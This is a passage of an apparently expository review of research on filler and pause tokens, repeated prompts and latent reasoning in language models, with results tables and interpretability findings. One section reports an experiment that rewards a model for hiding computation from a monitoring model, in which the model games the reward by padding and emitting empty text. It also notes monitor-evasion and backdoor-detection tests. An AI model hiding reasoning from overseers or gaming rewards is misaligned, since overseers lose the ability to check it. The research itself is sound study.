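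Models trained on problems with dots and no chains of thought stayed at about 71% accuracy for lists of 14 in all three runs, no better than without filler. Another experiment used chains that look more like human reasoning. These added the first digits of a triple and went on to the next digits only if the sum was zero, so later steps depended on earlier ones. The model learned to use this reasoning when it could write out the steps, but in eight of nine runs the skill did not transfer to the dots. The model from the ninth run scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the filler, so it was hardly using the rest.

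The reason is that training gives the model no direct feedback on what it computes at the dots. A language model learns by predicting each token and adjusting its weights to reduce the error. A written sum such as 74 has a correct value, so the model gets feedback on it directly. After a dot, the correct next token is usually another dot, which the model can predict without doing any arithmetic. The only useful feedback comes from the final "true" or "false", and it has to teach the model both to compute something helpful at the dots and to use the result at the answer position. Neither skill improves the answer without the other, so there is little to push the model towards learning either.

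London and Kanade ran into the same problem when they trained two-layer transformers on parity, with strings of 20 to 300 bits. When the only feedback was the final answer, none of their models did better than guessing at any length, even with a pause token for every bit. So they trained each pause token to compute part of the first level of the circuit for parity. The first token's target was whether the string had at least one 1, the second's was whether it had at least two, and so on. With these hints, the model with pause tokens did best. A model without pause tokens did no better than guessing by 100 bits.

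Part of that difference arose because only the last position could read the whole string. When London and Kanade let positions read to their right as well, the model without pause tokens was almost perfect up to 200 bits. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the left-to-right model without pause tokens could not use the same hints and learned from the parity of the bits so far instead.

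Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, explain the difficulty using a harder version of parity, in which only a secret subset of the bits counts. If 16 of 30 bits decide the answer, there are about 145 million possible subsets. A model that has found 15 of the right bits still does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. The training signal therefore hardly changes as the model finds more of the right bits. Earlier work that they cite proves that no method of this general kind can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples and updates if the final answer is its only feedback.

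Intermediate targets split the search into smaller searches. The 16 secret bits form eight pairs, whose results form four pairs, then two, then one. Only 435 pairs exist among 30 bits, so a model that receives feedback on each pair's result can find the right ones.

Huang and colleagues begin with all these intermediate results written out in the text. Once the model has learned to predict the results, they replace the lowest level with blank padding, and the model has to work out the higher levels without seeing it. Each further stage removes another level, until only the 30 bits and blanks remain. This takes log₂ 16 = 4 stages. An earlier method by Deng and colleagues, which removes the steps one at a time, would need 15 stages.

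In a test with a four-layer transformer, the error jumped each time training removed a level of written steps, then quickly fell back. By the end, the model solved every validation problem with no reasoning in the text. The attention patterns show that in each layer, every position attended mainly to the two results it had to combine, so each layer handled one level of the tree. The method moves written steps into the model's existing layers, so it would not help with a tree that has more levels than the model has layers.

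Huang and colleagues prove that the method almost always succeeds on sufficiently long inputs, provided that the secret subset's size is a power of two and grows in proportion to the input. Their theorem applies to a simplified transformer that suits the task unusually well. They fix in advance which positions each layer updates, restrict what those positions can read to match the levels of the tree, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update. The theorem shows that padding can replace written reasoning when training provides the right steps in the right order, but ordinary training data seldom comes with such a tree of steps.

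### Pause tokens in language models

In 2023, Goyal and colleagues, mostly at Google, tried to teach a model of ordinary language to use extra positions. Their main model had a billion parameters. During pretraining, the long first phase when a model learns to predict text, they inserted copies of a new pause token at random places, so that pauses made up about a tenth of each text. The model had to predict only the words, not the pauses. During finetuning, the shorter phase when a model practises a particular task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer, and did the same in the test.

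For comparison, they trained one model without pauses and another with pauses only during finetuning. The table shows average scores over five finetuning runs, using whichever of 10 or 50 pauses scored better on each task.

| Task | No pauses | Pauses in finetuning only | Pauses in both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 34.8 |
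| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (factual recall) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

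With pauses in both phases, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks, but only SQuAD and CommonSenseQA showed large gains. The gain on GSM8K was one percentage point, about as large as the variation between runs. Choosing the better of two settings for each task also favours the pauses slightly. The most impressive gain, on SQuAD, did not appear in a smaller model with 130 million parameters.

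Adding pauses only during finetuning helped much less, and it lowered the score on two tasks. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pretraining makes a model settle on an answer quickly, and that a short finetuning phase does not undo this. The amount of feedback may matter too, because in pretraining every word that follows a pause is a target, and the model saw 200 billion tokens.

A further comparison suggests that most of the gain on SQuAD came from the pauses themselves. A model pretrained with pauses but finetuned and tested without them scored only 38.4. But a model trained with pauses in both phases did far worse than normal when the researchers removed them all in the test. Part of the benefit of pauses may be that removing them disrupts a model that is used to them, so a fair baseline has to be a model that learned to answer without pauses, as in the table.

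In these two early experiments, Goyal's model solved fewer than one in ten school mathematics problems, and Pfau's could solve only its puzzles. For several years, the experiments supported the view that filler helps only models trained with it from the start or given carefully designed examples. Larger models have since benefited from filler without such training, and researchers have also found better ways to train models to use it.

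### Putting targets at the empty positions

*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (Aichberger and Hochreiter, 2026) adds pause tokens to models that have finished ordinary pretraining, where Goyal and colleagues saw little benefit. It places short blocks of special tokens after the question. The blocks are the same for every question, so the model can process them all in a single forward pass.

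Their training has two stages. In the first, the model predicts the next step of a written solution after each block of blank tokens. The attention rules hide the other written steps, so the model must work out what it needs from the question and the blocks alone. In the second stage, the written steps are removed and the model predicts the final answer after every block. The first stage gives the blank tokens intermediate targets, which Pfau's dots lacked.

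On GSM8K, a version of Llama with one billion parameters scored 23.9% after training to answer at once, 42.1% with eight blocks, and 49.1% after training to write out its reasoning. A model with three billion parameters scored 36.2%, 48.8% and 66.9% under the same conditions. The blocks hardly delayed the answer. The smaller model began its answer after 16 milliseconds with or without them, compared with 420 milliseconds when it wrote out its reasoning first.

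Some of this gain may come from the training data rather than from extra computation at the blocks. The models that answered immediately were trained only on questions and answers, while the models with blocks were also trained on 386,000 worked solutions. A model might learn better arithmetic from those solutions and need few of the extra positions to apply it. The smaller model's accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range of block numbers and sizes, which would be surprising if each block performed an essential step. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same solutions but tested without blocks.

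Other researchers have moved away from tokens that are always the same. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to use reserved tokens from outside ordinary language as a reasoning trace. If the model chooses different tokens for different questions, they can pass on results and no longer count as filler, even though nobody can read them. Methods that feed continuous vectors back into the model move even further away from fixed tokens.

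### Rewards alone did not teach it

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve a model's written reasoning. The model tries a problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method needs no worked solutions, so in principle a model could learn to use empty tokens by itself. Baherwani and colleagues tried this kind of training on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba that benefited from filler in only a few settings before the training.

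The model saw ten solved examples with various fillers between question and answer, such as animal names, colours or numbers. It then wrote its own filler and gave an answer, and training rewarded only the answer. On four-digit multiplication, the model had settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 training steps. On longer arithmetic problems, its choice of fillers kept changing until late in training. It also used fillers that were not in the examples, including lists of cities and shapes.

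None of this made the filler much more useful, since the model also became better at the tasks without it. On multiplication, the model's own filler raised the chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right by only 1.07 percentage points, and hardly raised the chance of getting a single attempt right. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler might let the model explore several candidate answers internally, but they present no direct evidence, and more varied guessing would produce the same pattern. They also tried supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates examples instead of earning rewards, but no configuration produced a benefit from filler that lasted into the test.

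The negative result fits the earlier ones because a reward for the final answer, like Pfau's training on dots alone, gives the filler positions no target of their own. The model can learn which lists of words tend to come before correct answers, but the reward does not specify what it should compute while it writes them. The experiment covered one model and two tasks, so it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve with another model or at a larger scale.

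In a related experiment, Baherwani and colleagues looked for hidden work inside reasoning that appeared normal. Qwen3-235B received two school mathematics questions and wrote a separate piece of reasoning for each, but only the second answer counted. One version of the reward favoured a short second piece, to encourage the model to hide work on the second question in its reasoning about the first. Instead, the model earned the reward more easily by padding the first piece with reasoning about the first question, which made the second short by comparison. When the researchers deleted the first piece, the second answer got no worse.

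In another version, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the first piece and lowered the reward if it contained anything relevant to the second question. Qwen then filled the first piece with empty text and still got 96.5% of the second questions right. Deleting the empty text reduced this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored the accuracy. The drop was therefore not a sign of hidden computation in the empty text, because the model needed only some token in that position.

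## Filler and repeated questions in models never trained for them

The training experiments suggest that blank tokens are hard to learn to use, so a model not trained to use them should gain nothing from a row of periods. The first tests on large commercial models mostly supported this prediction. Brauer and colleagues report that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of such models with periods and found no benefit.

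Other tests that year had models write the filler themselves, for instance by counting to 20 before answering. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not improve, and the last two often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. GPT-4 improved by about ten percentage points on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K but not at all on quadratic sequences, and its scores on addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to interpret. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on GSM8K, which may explain the improvement on that test.

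### Immediate answers to maths problems

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reported the opposite result in December 2025. Greenblatt told each model to reply with only a number. Each prompt began with ten solved problems, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. Where the company's software allowed it, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply with "Answer:", so that the model's next tokens had to be the answer. The filler version added a count from 1 to some number after the problem, and the repeat version included the problem several times.

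One dataset consisted of 3,000 computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, though some comparisons used only 600 of them. A typical expression is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. The model has to calculate −35 × 23 = −805, then −27, then 1,836, then −1,901, and subtract that from 133 to reach 2,034. Only the 133 can be worked out separately. The other five operations must be done in order, so the task does not obviously suit filler.

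The other dataset had 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle schools, and from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105). Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, answered 80 to 90% of their problems immediately, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorised the answers.

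On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when it answered immediately, 51.0% after a count to 300, and 51.2% when it saw the problem five times. On the 600 arithmetic expressions, its score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% after a count to 100 and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem.

A gain of six points on 907 problems is only about 53 extra correct answers. Greenblatt gave the model the same problems in both runs and used a paired test, which compares the two results for each problem. Most problems are easy enough to solve in both runs or too hard to solve in either, so pairing removes much of the noise, and the p-value is about 4 in 10 million. If the two runs had used different problems, it would have been about 0.01.

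### How much filler, and which models

The benefit grows smoothly with the amount of extra text, but most of the gain comes early. On the full set of arithmetic expressions, Opus 4.5 scored 46.2% with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two, 58.5% with three and 60.4% with ten. Forty copies did no better than five. The gain from filler followed a similar curve until the filler became too long. Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% with a count to 30 and 58.7% with a count to 100, but only 55.5% with a count to 1,000. The kind of filler made little difference to this model. Rows of dots and "lorem ipsum" text raised its competition score about as much as counting did.

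Greenblatt ran a shorter comparison on many other models, using the amounts that had worked well for Anthropic's. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Arithmetic: at once | Ten copies | Count to 100 | Competition: at once | Five copies | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
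| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% | 46.1–47.1% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |

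Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain. Five copies of the problem raised its competition score from 19.2% to 21.9% (p = 0.016), but Greenblatt has no filler results for it. GPT-4 gained nothing from filler or repeated questions, so its 2023 improvement on GSM8K did not carry over to these problems. DeepSeek V3's gain from filler on competition problems (p = 0.031) is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce about one such result among the 17 models tested.

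Some models did worse with repeated questions or filler. GPT-5.1 fell from 15.7% to 13.5% on arithmetic with ten copies of the question, a small drop that could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% on arithmetic with filler, a drop far too large to be chance. This is odd because repeating the question helped the same model so much.

Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeated questions at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, and that all models above it gain about the same amount. A rise from 20% to 25% is hard to compare with one from 45% to 50%, so Greenblatt converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a strong high-school competitor needs for problems the model solves about half the time. Opus 4.5 estimated these solving times, which were not measured on students. Repeating the question lengthened the time horizon by a factor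 of about 1.3, for example from three minutes to about four. The benefit of filler seems to grow more gradually with ability, up to the same limit.

### Chains of facts

Filler also helps with questions that need little calculation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, which makes two steps, or "hops", without writing the first one down. In one three-hop question, the model must name the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

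When a count to 300 followed the question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model stayed at or near chance.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores, at least for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Guessing doesn't explain the correct answers either, because Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

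The model needs the number 86 before it can look up radon, so the two lookups must happen in sequence. Extra width can still help as long as both fit within the model's layers. Four-hop questions seem to fail because the layers run out. But when Greenblatt put tables of all the facts into the prompt and repeated both the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. The model therefore has enough layers for four steps if each step only involves matching text. Recalling a fact from its weights probably either takes more layers or can happen only in some of them.

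Models did better when they could look up the facts independently and add them, as expected if width is easier to obtain than depth. Greenblatt had expected an even bigger difference. In 2023 another researcher, Leo Gao, set a harder question that combines the two kinds of task, as a test of future models. The model has to add Euler's age at death to the number of faces on a cube, then name the element with that atomic number (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. With filler, it answered only 36% of a larger set of similar questions correctly, so Gao's question was probably one of the easier ones.

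Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt prefilled its reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated the scores. Marking responses with reasoning as wrong can also lower scores, because some amounts of filler and repetition make Gemini reason much more often. If the arithmetic test used the same rule, Gemini 3 Pro's scores there may have collapsed because it kept reasoning when told not to, rather than because filler made its arithmetic worse.

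### Repeating the whole prompt

Repeating a question gives the model extra positions, as filler does, and also lets it read the beginning of the question after seeing the end. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) measured how much this helps beyond mathematics in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on science questions, general knowledge, school mathematics and two list puzzles of their own. They asked the models not to reason.

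Repeating the prompt produced a significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would give only three or four gains and about as many losses.

Repetition helped most when the prompt put the material before the question about it. One puzzle lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model first processes the names without having seen the question, but in the second copy it can use the question while processing them. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this puzzle from 21% to 97%. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question than after it.

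Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with periods to the same length, which brought no improvement, so the gain from repetition in their tests came from rereading and not from the extra positions alone. This fits Greenblatt's finding that filler did nothing for GPT-4o or the small Claude 3 Haiku, both of which Leviathan and colleagues tested. But GPT-4o also gained nothing from repeats on Greenblatt's maths problems. There is much less to discover on a second reading of a short sum than of a list of 50 names.

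The effects of filler and repeated questions also vary by model. Repeating the question helped Qwen3-235B on competition problems (p = 0.00007) but filler did not, so the benefit probably came from rereading the question. Both methods helped Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 about equally, which suggests that these models could use the extra positions even when there was nothing in them to reread.

### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

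Baherwani and colleagues extended the comparison in July 2026. They tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's. Each task had 1,000 problems, and the prompt included ten solved examples. The filler in this table is a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic: at once | With count | Change | Multiplication: at once | With count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
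| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | 72.8% | +7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% | 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% | 65.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | 26.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | 30.9% | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.1 | 98.5% | 100.0% | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% | 77.9% | +7.3 |
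| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | −0.6 | 92.0% | 95.1% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | −2.9 | 99.3% | 99.2% | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | +0.6 | 77.0% | 82.7% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | +0.2 | 31.5% | 35.8% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 69.2% | −0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 13 points, but the table lists a gain of 30 for Opus 4.6. The difference arises because Opus 4.6 is one of three models, marked with an asterisk, whose companies do not let users write the beginning of the reply, so nothing forces the model to answer straight after the filler. When Opus 4.6 had to produce the count itself, it went on to reason openly in about 90% of its outputs. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which left roughly 100 of the 1,000 problems. These were probably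 the easy ones, because a model is more likely to reason about a hard sum than an easy one.

The Opus 4.5 results show how large this distortion can be. When the model was free to reason, it did so in 61% of its outputs and got 67.4% of the remaining problems right. When the researchers prefilled "Answer:", it almost never reasoned, and it scored 57.0% on the full set. Selection almost doubled the apparent gain, from 11 points to 22. Another run with reasoning blocked reached 58.3%, a gain of 12.5 points, which may be the source of the abstract's figure of 13. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is not a usable estimate of filler's effect.

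The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±1.6 points for Opus 4.5, but with 1,000 problems, that is about one standard error, so a 95% interval should be about twice as wide. The table's 10-point gains are still reliable, but changes of three or four points in either direction, such as those for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5, are less certain.

Only the Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash clearly gained on arithmetic, while several open-weight models also improved on multiplication. This may be partly because multiplication has more parts that a model can work out independently. Multiplying two four-digit numbers, for example, involves 16 single-digit products, none of which depends on another.

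Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, prime numbers, US states, fruits and random symbols. Nearly all helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it, but Qwen3-235B was much more sensitive to the type of filler. On multiplication with 100 filler tokens, the average gain across types was 1.6 points with two solved examples, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. The types that did the most harm without examples were often the most useful with five or ten.

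With a list of animals as filler, Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score fell from 90.6% to zero because the model produced extremely long outputs instead of short answers. A large loss or gain with filler can therefore come from a change in what the model writes rather than in its ability to multiply.

Filler helped more after the question than before it, as expected from the structure of a transformer. Opus 4.5 improved by 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause" was repeated many times after the question, but by only 1.6 points when the repetitions came before it. On arithmetic, it gained 6.7 points with the pauses after the question and lost 1.6 with them before. When the model generated the pauses itself, the gains were slightly larger than with pauses placed after the question, at 10.2 points on multiplication and 7.7 on arithmetic.

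### Why DeepSeek V3 gains on some tasks

Brauer and colleagues found much larger gains in two Chinese models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They used five solved examples and four kinds of task. The table gives the best results they report.

| Task | Model | At once | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number (Mozart's age at death plus 93) | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
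| Sum of two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or element | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A letter in the name of a capital or element | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

DeepSeek's three-point gain on sums of atomic numbers is the net result of changes in both directions. With counting as the filler, 135 of 1,500 answers changed from wrong to right. Those changes alone would have raised accuracy by nine points, so dozens of other answers must have changed from right to wrong.

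Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse on the task with one fact. As in Greenblatt's tests, very long filler lowered the scores. The effect was not universal among large open models. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on the letter task, from 43% to 47%, but not on addition.

Kimi K2.5, a later model that Moonshot trained to reason in writing, also improved, from 39% to 48% on atomic numbers and from 31% to 46% on equations. Its score on the equations also rose when it wrote the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked it to write 25 dots or count to 25 before answering. In the attempts that followed the format, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with dots and 45.8% with counting. These figures leave out 29% of the attempts, but only 1% contained open reasoning, so this test avoids the main problem that affected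 Opus 4.6.

Filler almost doubled DeepSeek V3's score on the equations but barely changed its score on Greenblatt's arithmetic, which went from 16.7% to 18.0%. Baherwani and colleagues argue that filler helps only if a model already has some minimum ability at the task, since Qwen3.5-397B scored near zero on arithmetic in one set-up and no filler helped it. However, DeepSeek's low starting score can't fully explain its small gain on arithmetic, because filler doubled Kimi K2's score on its equations from a similar starting level.

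The tasks probably matter more. An equations prompt gives several variables nonsense names and defines some of them in terms of others. To answer one example, the model must find that bec is 50, double it to 100, subtract 21 to get cad = 79, double that to 158 and subtract 29 to reach 129. The numbers are small and each step is easy. Much of the difficulty is in finding the right variables among the irrelevant ones, and the model can search for them at different filler positions at the same time.

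Greenblatt's expressions have a similar number of steps, but the steps are much harder. Dividing −805 by 30 may take several layers, and so may multiplying the result by −68. If DeepSeek V3 runs out of layers on most of these expressions, more positions will not help it. Results from the later DeepSeek V3.2 fit this explanation. It gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on nested arithmetic, even though it immediately solved about twice as many nested problems as V3 had solved of Greenblatt's. Opus 4.5 may gain on both because it has more layers or needs fewer per step, but Anthropic has not published the model's design.

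The prompts also differed, as Greenblatt tried only one length of filler when testing DeepSeek on arithmetic, chosen because it worked well for Anthropic's models. Filler length is unlikely to be the main reason for the different results, since every length that Brauer and colleagues tried helped with the equations. A direct test would keep their prompt and gradually make the numbers larger to see whether the benefit disappears.

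### Beyond arithmetic, and next to written reasoning

Greenblatt warned in 2025 that filler might help only with arithmetic, even on word problems, where arithmetic could be what limits the model. Later results make this unlikely. Finding the last letter of a capital's name involves no calculation beyond locating the letter. All 17 of Baherwani's fillers raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy at counting the variables in a short piece of code.

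The tasks tested so far cover a narrow range. Each has a short answer that the model reaches by recalling facts, matching names or doing small calculations, and most are generated by a program from templates. None shows that filler helps a model plan, find a flaw in an argument or write a program. Greenblatt proposed testing whether it helps models recognise code that contains a hidden backdoor. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks while preventing written reasoning, using 43 benchmarks that include coding, tool use and reasoning about scheming. It measures difficulty by how long people take to solve each question.

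The easier synthetic tasks are also becoming useless for testing filler in the strongest models. GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced, answered 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, leaving almost no room for improvement. Testing whether filler still helps such models requires harder questions.

Written reasoning helps far more than filler where both have been measured. Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered immediately, 51.0% after a count to 300, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Filler therefore closed about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing, and a count to 3,000 did no better than a count to 300. On chains of facts, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and 34% with filler, well below the 96.8% Opus 4.5 reached with written reasoning.

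Filler in the prompt adds much less delay than filler the model generates, because the model processes the prompt in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating a prompt did not usually delay the answer, except with very long prompts to Anthropic's models. But when they asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. They had expected this, because models that reason in writing often begin by repeating parts of the question.

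## What happens inside the model at filler positions

Accuracy scores show that filler helps some models, but not what those models compute at the filler positions. To find out, researchers have to read and change a model's internal states, which outsiders can do only if its weights are public. Brauer and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

The paper reports averages over hundreds of questions like its example, which adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Its results therefore describe what the model typically does with such numbers, since the paper does not trace this example on its own.

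### From the question to the dots to the answer

The answer position is the last token before the model's reply. With or without filler, 70 to 90% of its attention goes to the instructions and solved examples at the top of the prompt. Only the rest can bring in information about the current question.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3's direct attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. When dots follow the question, it gets only 3 to 4% of the attention at that layer, while the dots get 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. With ten dots, the question and the filler together receive about as much attention as the question did alone.

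The dots, in turn, direct 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers. At layer 40, later dots also direct 19 to 23% of their attention to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that replaces most of the direct connection between question and answer. They measured this attention on sums with a single fact, using 100 questions for each length of filler.

Some tokens attract a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing, so attention weights alone can't show whether filler dots pass useful information to later positions. That depends on what information the dots' hidden states contain.

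### Finding 74, 6 and 80

The logit lens takes a vector *h* from an earlier layer and converts it to token probabilities the same way the model converts its final vector. It applies the model's final rescaling to *h*, then multiplies the result by *W*, the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the vector most resembles.

Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and filler position, looked only at number tokens, and checked whether the top-ranked one was exactly right. The table shows where each value was easiest to read in DeepSeek V3 with ten filler dots, on the 244 of 1,000 two-fact sums that the model answered correctly.

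| Value | Position | Layer | Top number exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (74) | The label "Filler:" in front of the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second fact (6) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact appears at early filler positions and the second at later ones, but both are clearest at about the same depth. The model therefore does two independent lookups in parallel, as expected if filler adds width. The sum appears several layers later because it needs both results. Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position, but the two facts are fainter there and don't have separate positions.

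The layer numbers show the layer at which a value becomes readable, which may be later than where the model first represents it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens assumes an intermediate vector is already in the format the output layer expects. A decoded token also shows at most that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

The pattern does not seem to depend on the details of the method. Brauer and colleagues used models with weights compressed to 4 bits, but they found much the same pattern in DeepSeek V3 at its original precision, except that the second fact was clearest four positions later. All three values also appeared at the same layers and positions, with accuracies within two points, under a different readout called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a vector would affect the later layers.

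*Understanding hidden computations in chain of thought* found similar evidence in a four-layer model trained to solve 3SUM, the problem of finding three entries that add up to zero, with dots in place of written steps. The paper's analysis of lower-ranked tokens suggested that the original steps were still represented at the dot positions.

### Correct facts and a missing sum

DeepSeek V3 got the other 756 sums wrong, but it usually still represented both facts at the filler positions. When Brauer and colleagues combined the readouts from all filler positions, the two facts were the top two numbers in 34% of correct answers and 55% of wrong ones. The sum was among the top two in 22% of correct answers but only 2% of wrong ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. The facts probably rank higher in wrong answers because the sum rarely takes one of the top two places.

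In a typical failure on tungsten and carbon, the model finds 74 and 6 but never reaches their sum, 80. But the measurement detects only the correct sum, so it can't distinguish a model that added wrongly from one that didn't add at all.

One possible reason is that the facts become available too late, leaving too few layers for the addition. Brauer and colleagues don't test this, but they cite work by Biran and colleagues on two-hop questions. In that work, copying a state from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which suggests that the model had the necessary information but too few layers left to use it.

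Models fail differently on other tasks. When the question was about a letter in the name of a capital city, the city was found less often when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly (48% against 58% in DeepSeek V3). In some of the wrong cases, the model had apparently not recalled the city.

### Moving one question's dots into another

The lens can't show whether the model uses the values at the dots. Brauer and colleagues tested this by transplanting part of the KV cache from one question to another.

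Suppose the target question is tungsten plus 62 (74 + 62 = 136) and the donor question is silicon plus 62 (14 + 62 = 76). The researchers run the model on both, with the same number of dots. At every layer, they replace the keys and values at the target's dots with those from the donor's dots. The target's question and solved examples are unchanged, so only the dots can carry information about silicon. The model then answers from the mixed cache.

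Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token. The model gave the donor's answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally answered the donor's question correctly and the target's incorrectly. A mere cue could not have favoured the donor's answer over any other number.

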